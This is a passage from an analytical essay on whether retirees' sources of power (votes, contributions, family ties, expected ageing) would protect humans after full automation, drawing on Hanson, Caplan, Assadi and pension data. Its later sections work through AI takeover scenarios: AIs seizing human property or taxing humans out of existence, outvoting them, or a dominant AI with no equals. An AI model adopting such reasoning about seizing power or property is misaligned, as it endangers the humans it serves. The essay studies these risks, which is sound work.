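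But besides lacking a vote, children have paid no contributions, and adults do not expect to become children. Children do have parents who love them, so the comparison counts most clearly against the idea that family ties are enough to protect a group's interests. Parents of young children were less likely to vote, however, which complicates even this conclusion. In 1982, 38 per cent of householders whose children were all under six voted, against 61 per cent of family householders with no children at home. Politics was also not the only reason that children fell behind. Preston links 44 per cent of the rise in their poverty rate to the growing share of households headed by women without a husband present.

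The comparison also weakens a simple version of the leverage argument, because the government cut programmes for its future taxpayers and spared retirees.

### Pensions without elections

If retirees get their pensions by voting, democracies should spend more on pensions than dictatorships do. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin compared public pension spending in 90 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found no difference once they allowed for income and the age of the population. Before that adjustment, fully democratic countries spent 3.7 per cent of GDP more than fully undemocratic ones, but they were also richer and had older populations.

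*Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2003, published as a journal article in 2004) repeats the test with more controls. Using pension data from 110 countries, it estimates that thirty years of full democracy lowers pension spending by 0.08 per cent of GDP compared with thirty years of full autocracy. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 per cent of GDP to a rise of 0.8 per cent. By contrast, each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with an increase in pension spending of about 0.6 per cent of GDP.

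In the 2002 paper, Mulligan and colleagues also found no difference between democracies and other countries in how fast spending rises as the population ages. This result is more telling, because if old people's votes drive spending, ageing should push it up faster where those votes count.

In southern Europe, they could follow the same countries over time. Spain and Portugal were dictatorships until the mid-1970s, while Italy was a democracy throughout. From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, pension spending rose by 6.2 per cent of GDP in both Spain and Italy, and by 4.9 per cent in Portugal. In Spain and Portugal, spending grew at much the same pace before and after the dictatorships ended. Greece was the exception, with spending that hardly grew under the military regime of 1967 to 1974 and then rose quickly under democracy.

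These findings suggest that a government can have reasons other than elections to pay pensions. Dictators also need some popular support, and workers under a dictatorship have parents and expect to grow old. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin's theory, in which retirees gain influence from their free time, also predicts little difference between democracies and dictatorships. But all of these dictatorships relied on their workers, so the results are compatible with the collective reading of the leverage argument.

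Votes may still help retirees despite these results. Mulligan and colleagues acknowledge that the economic historian Peter Lindert had earlier found higher social spending in democracies with higher turnout. Their data also stop in 1990, before most of the ageing that worries Vlandas, and they measure government spending, which is weak evidence of how hard it is to cut a pension once people are drawing it.

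### The Greek cuts after 2010

Greece later cut pensions when its elected government no longer controlled its own budget. From 2010 the government depended on loans from other euro-area countries and the International Monetary Fund, and the lenders made pension savings a condition. Governments of both left and right made cuts, including to pensions that people were already drawing.

Throughout the cuts, Greek pensioners still had their votes, their contribution records, their families and the sympathy of workers who hoped to retire. None of these prevented the cuts, so the episode cannot show which source of support matters most. It suggests that all of them work mainly by putting pressure on a country's own government, and help much less when the money comes from lenders who do not answer to its voters. But Greece was also in a severe depression, in which workers were losing wages and jobs,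 and pensioners might have lost even more without their votes.

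## Would retirees' sources of power survive full automation?

Some writers expect AI to let all humans retire, and think this could go well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a future in which people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, making human labour obsolete. In an interview with Coda Story, he suggests that people might still have a role as consumers, and compares such a world to a Disneyland that runs without staff but still needs children to enjoy it. However, the comparison doesn't explain why whoever controls such a world would let people share in what it produces.

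In 2009, Robin Hanson compared living among robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, he argued, so they don't much mind whether the locals value those skills. They want low prices, people they like and neighbours who won't rob them. Hanson concluded that people should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots obey a law that protects property. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he repeats his advice that humans and machines should keep the peace with each other through the same institutions they use among themselves.

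His 2016 book *The Age of Em* applies the idea to a world run by ems, software copies of human brains. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he predicts that all humans would have to retire quickly but would be rich collectively, because they would start out owning everything the new economy grew from. In the book, he calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans become the retirees of this world. Hanson argues that people today refrain from killing retirees and taking their property partly because they have social ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on. Ems might hold back for the same reasons. They wouldn't expect to become human, as workers expect to become old, but they would retire too. After a career that felt like a century, an em would have to move to a slower speed, which would leave it vulnerable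 in much the same way as a human.

Humans could be rich as a group while many of them owned nothing, so Hanson advises making sure that everyone has assets or insurance before ems (computer emulations of human brains) arrive.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think governments would look after people without assets after full automation. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. Their example is Qatar, where, by their figures, migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They argue that full automation would put every human in the position of a Qatari citizen, with thousands of robots in place of the migrants. If the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, they calculate, the government could lower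 the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Those payments would total about $40 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces today.

Under full automation, there might well be enough money to support citizens who don't work. But Qatar, like Oman, is an example of a state's generosity, not of its citizens' power. Qatar's emir is not elected, and its migrant workers are not more capable than the citizens they work for.

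### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson's own assumptions undermine the hope. Ems think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan estimates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be about 40 per cent. This implies roughly 100 generations a year, since 0.995^100 is about 0.6.

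The result depends heavily on what counts as a generation. Hanson's ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so a human year feels like 1,000 years to them. Generations of 25 em years would bring the risk per human year down to 18 per cent. If a generation lasts a century, the length of an em's career, the risk is 5 per cent, which still adds up to 63 per cent over twenty human years. Caplan chose the 0.5 per cent only as an illustration. He also gives every generation the same risk, whereas a custom that has lasted for fifty generations may be safer than a new one.

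Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which might last a year or two. In a second post for Econlib, Caplan pointed out that Hanson had not answered his calculation. Caplan isn't worried, because he expects people to copy only docile minds, which he thinks would pose no serious threat.

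A commenter on an internet forum gives three reasons why young people don't vote to kill the retired and share out their property: they want to retire themselves one day, they care about their parents, and they would struggle to organise against the power that old people have accumulated. The commenter thinks that only the difficulty of organising might also restrain AIs, and not for long if the AIs were much cleverer than people.

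Another participant replied that anyone who robbed a weaker group would show others how to rob them in turn. On this view, secure property suits everyone if nobody knows who will be weak later and everyone either dislikes risk or gains from investment and trade. The participant added that humans even keep groups like the Amish around.

Guive Assadi argues for this view most fully in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the property of Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because a seizure would make everyone else fear being next and stop working and investing. If AIs could own property and earn wages, he argues, they would have the same reason not to seize human property, even from owners who produced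 nothing.

His main historical evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war after losing a world war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. More fundamentally, the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that property rights are useful because they let productive people plan and invest, and humans would produce nothing under full automation. The Soviet example doesn't test that situation, because the Bolsheviks took factories and grain from people whose work the economy needed.

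A simple calculation, not made by Assadi, shows how large a risk AIs would have to fear for his argument to work. Suppose humans own 20 per cent of all property and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seized the human share and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would be 25 per cent richer, but the precedent might create a risk that each would later lose everything. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would gain from the seizure unless that risk was above 20 per cent. If humans owned only 2 per cent, a risk of just over 2 per cent would be enough to deter it. Humans would therefore be safer the less they owned, and they would be least safe at the beginning of Hanson's scenario, when they own nearly everything. Any fighting or loss of investment would make a seizure less attractive, however much humans owned.

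However, AIs might not need to seize anything. The commenter who doubted that AIs would be restrained suggested that they could vote for taxes on land and other resources so high that humans could not survive. AIs that use land productively could pay such a tax, while a human living on savings could not. The tax would probably also alarm other owners less than an open seizure, because governments already tax property and owners still invest.

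### If a few people control the AI

Whether retirees' sources of power would survive depends on who is in charge. If a small group of people controlled the AI, they would still have parents and grow old themselves. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), considers a version of this outcome and treats it as unlikely but catastrophic. In his version of the leverage argument, elites would have no incentive to pay for a basic income and might reverse twentieth-century reforms such as public education. No one can test this yet, so any judgment about whether a particular source of power would survive is an inference from how retirees fare today.

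Votes would protect people only if those in control had to obey the result. Labour gave way on winter fuel because it feared the next election, and a government fears an election only if it expects to leave office when it loses. A defeated government whose officials and troops were machines would need very few people's help to stay in power, as with Duvenaud's coup. It would have to leave only if whoever controlled the machines accepted the result, or if the machines refused to serve a government that had lost. A constitution could try to ensure this by dividing control of the machines among rival institutions. Whether that division held would matter more to retirees than their turnout. Retirees would also lose the advantage of free time, since everyone would have it.

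Barnett and colleagues are more confident in democracy. They argue that rich people have only a modest influence on politics, because campaign spending has small effects on voters and the rich have failed to stop progressive taxes and large welfare programmes. They add that public social spending in developed countries has risen over the past century from under 10 per cent of GDP to between 15 and 35 per cent. But the rich needed other people's work throughout that period. Carvalho argues instead that governments built these welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. If he is right, a ruling group with a robot army would have less reason to keep them.

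Past contributions would protect some people for a while. Britain requires 35 years of contributions for a full state pension, so someone whose work ended at 38 after 14 years of contributions would have earned two-fifths of one, and someone still at school would have earned nothing. The state could credit people with years they never worked, but the pension would then be a right of citizenship, and its defenders could no longer say that people had paid for it. Almost everyone who had ever worked would be dead within about seventy years, unless medicine reversed ageing, which Barnett and colleagues think possible.

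A contribution record would also be worth little without a new source of money to fund pensions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of policies for moving to a fully automated economy, predicts that income will shift from workers to the owners of capital and AI. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to capital, and pays 10 in pensions. A contribution rate of about 17 per cent of wages covers the pensions. If automation cuts wages to 5 and raises capital income to 95, the same pensions would cost twice the wage bill but only 10.5 per cent of capital income. If the economy then grew tenfold while wages stayed at 5, the pensions would cost about 1 per cent of capital income.

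So pensions would be easy to afford, but only if the government could tax the owners of AI. *Position* calls for governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive. Acting early would help because voters would still have some leverage when the law passed. But a later government could repeal the tax, just as Congress kept the right to change Social Security after workers had paid in.

Family ties would still give people influence, but only if they had relatives in power. Today most pensioners have a child or a nephew whose vote and work count for something. If instead 10,000 people controlled the AI and each cared about 100 relatives and friends, together they would protect at most a million people, or one in 8,000 of the world's population. Carvalho expects looser ties to weaken too, with elites cutting themselves off from everyone else in isolated palace households. The rulers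 might still support strangers, which would be cheap at 1 per cent of capital income, but people who lived on that support would have no way to make it continue.

The expectation of growing old would also do less to protect retirees than it does now. Unlike a worker in his fifties, the owner of an AI company will never need a state pension, so his own ageing gives him no reason to pay for one. He does have a reason to want a rule that frail people keep what they own, because he will one day depend on guards and doctors he can't supervise. That rule would help retired shareholders but not people living on benefits. If medicine did reverse ageing, he would have less reason to want even that rule.

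Property looks like the strongest protection in this world, and Caplan thinks Hanson underrates it. He argues that if humans owned most of the em economy, they would control it, just as majority shareholders would control General Motors without assembling cars. Hanson replied to a reader's similar point by asking how much control stockholders have over public companies. A pensioner with shares in an AI company could vote at its annual meeting, but she would rely on a court to enforce the result and on someone to carry out the court's order. If the company's managers controlled the machines that did both jobs, her shares would be no more secure than her political vote.

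### If AIs hold power themselves

If AIs were in charge, human votes could lose their force even in honest elections. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons and take over nearly all work. Humans become a minority of the electorate and have little power even if they vote together. With eight billion humans and eight trillion AIs, the ratio raised in the forum exchange, humans would cast about one vote in a thousand. Retirees can win as a minority today because many workers side with them, and humans would need similar support from AIs.

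Assadi proposes economic rights for AIs, such as earning wages and owning property, but not the right to vote. Keeping the electorate human would prevent AIs from outnumbering human voters, but AIs would have to keep obeying laws made by people much less capable than themselves. Their interest in secure property might give them a reason to respect human ownership, but it gives them much less reason to accept a human parliament that could tax them heavily.

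Past contributions would give humans only a weak claim on AIs. Workers respect a retiree's record partly because they are building their own under the same rules. An AI would have no such record to protect unless it also expected a pension. Its designers might have trained it to honour old promises or care about people, and such training could protect humans very well. But that protection would come from the AI's values, not from any power humans still had. Hanson hoped that a shared law would make relying on those values unnecessary.

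Family ties would survive a little better among Hanson's ems, which would remember human parents and friends. But he expects most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans, so most people would have no relative among them. Other kinds of AI would have no human family. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about 70 retirees. Many thought that only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking their property, and he struggled to convince them that there were also economic reasons. If they were right, humans living among machines without that empathy could take little comfort from Hanson's comparison.

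Of retirees' sources of power, workers' expectation of growing old themselves may be the hardest to replace, because an AI will never become human. A reader of *Retiring Humans* suggested that robots could organise around their difference from humans, because it marks off a large group more clearly than any division in today's societies. Assadi doubts that they would. He argues that most obvious divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that this one would become dangerous mainly if humans kept AIs as slaves.

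He also suggests that obsolescence could play the role for AIs that old age plays for human workers. New AIs would keep overtaking older ones, so an AI that is useful today could expect to end up like the humans, obsolete but still owning what it had earned. As he told AXRP, a rule that those who do not work shall not eat "is not good for anyone who's planning to retire at some point". He was cautious about the comparison with human retirees, because people have special norms about the old. He also said he had no idea whether AIs would want to retire, and Filan pointed out that a company building an AI to do work would prefer one that didn't.

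The substitute works only if AIs become obsolete. If AIs could keep upgrading themselves, or their owners could do it for them, no AI would need to fear ending up like the humans. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answers that engineers can record an AI's training and inspect its workings far more easily than they can with a brain, so AIs would probably be easier to improve.

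Assadi accepts that his argument would also fail if one AI became so powerful that it had no equals to fear, or if AIs could cooperate so well that they no longer needed property rights to keep the peace. He sees a 5 to 10 per cent chance of runaway improvement in AI software, which could produce such a dominant AI. If AIs gain power gradually, he expects them to build up property under human law and to have a stake in keeping that law. His worst case is Tasmania, where British settlers in the nineteenth century destroyed a people with whom they shared no legal system and among whom they saw no one to negotiate with. Humans who had lived under the same law as AIs for decades would be in a stronger position, but they would still be relying on the AIs to need that law among themselves.
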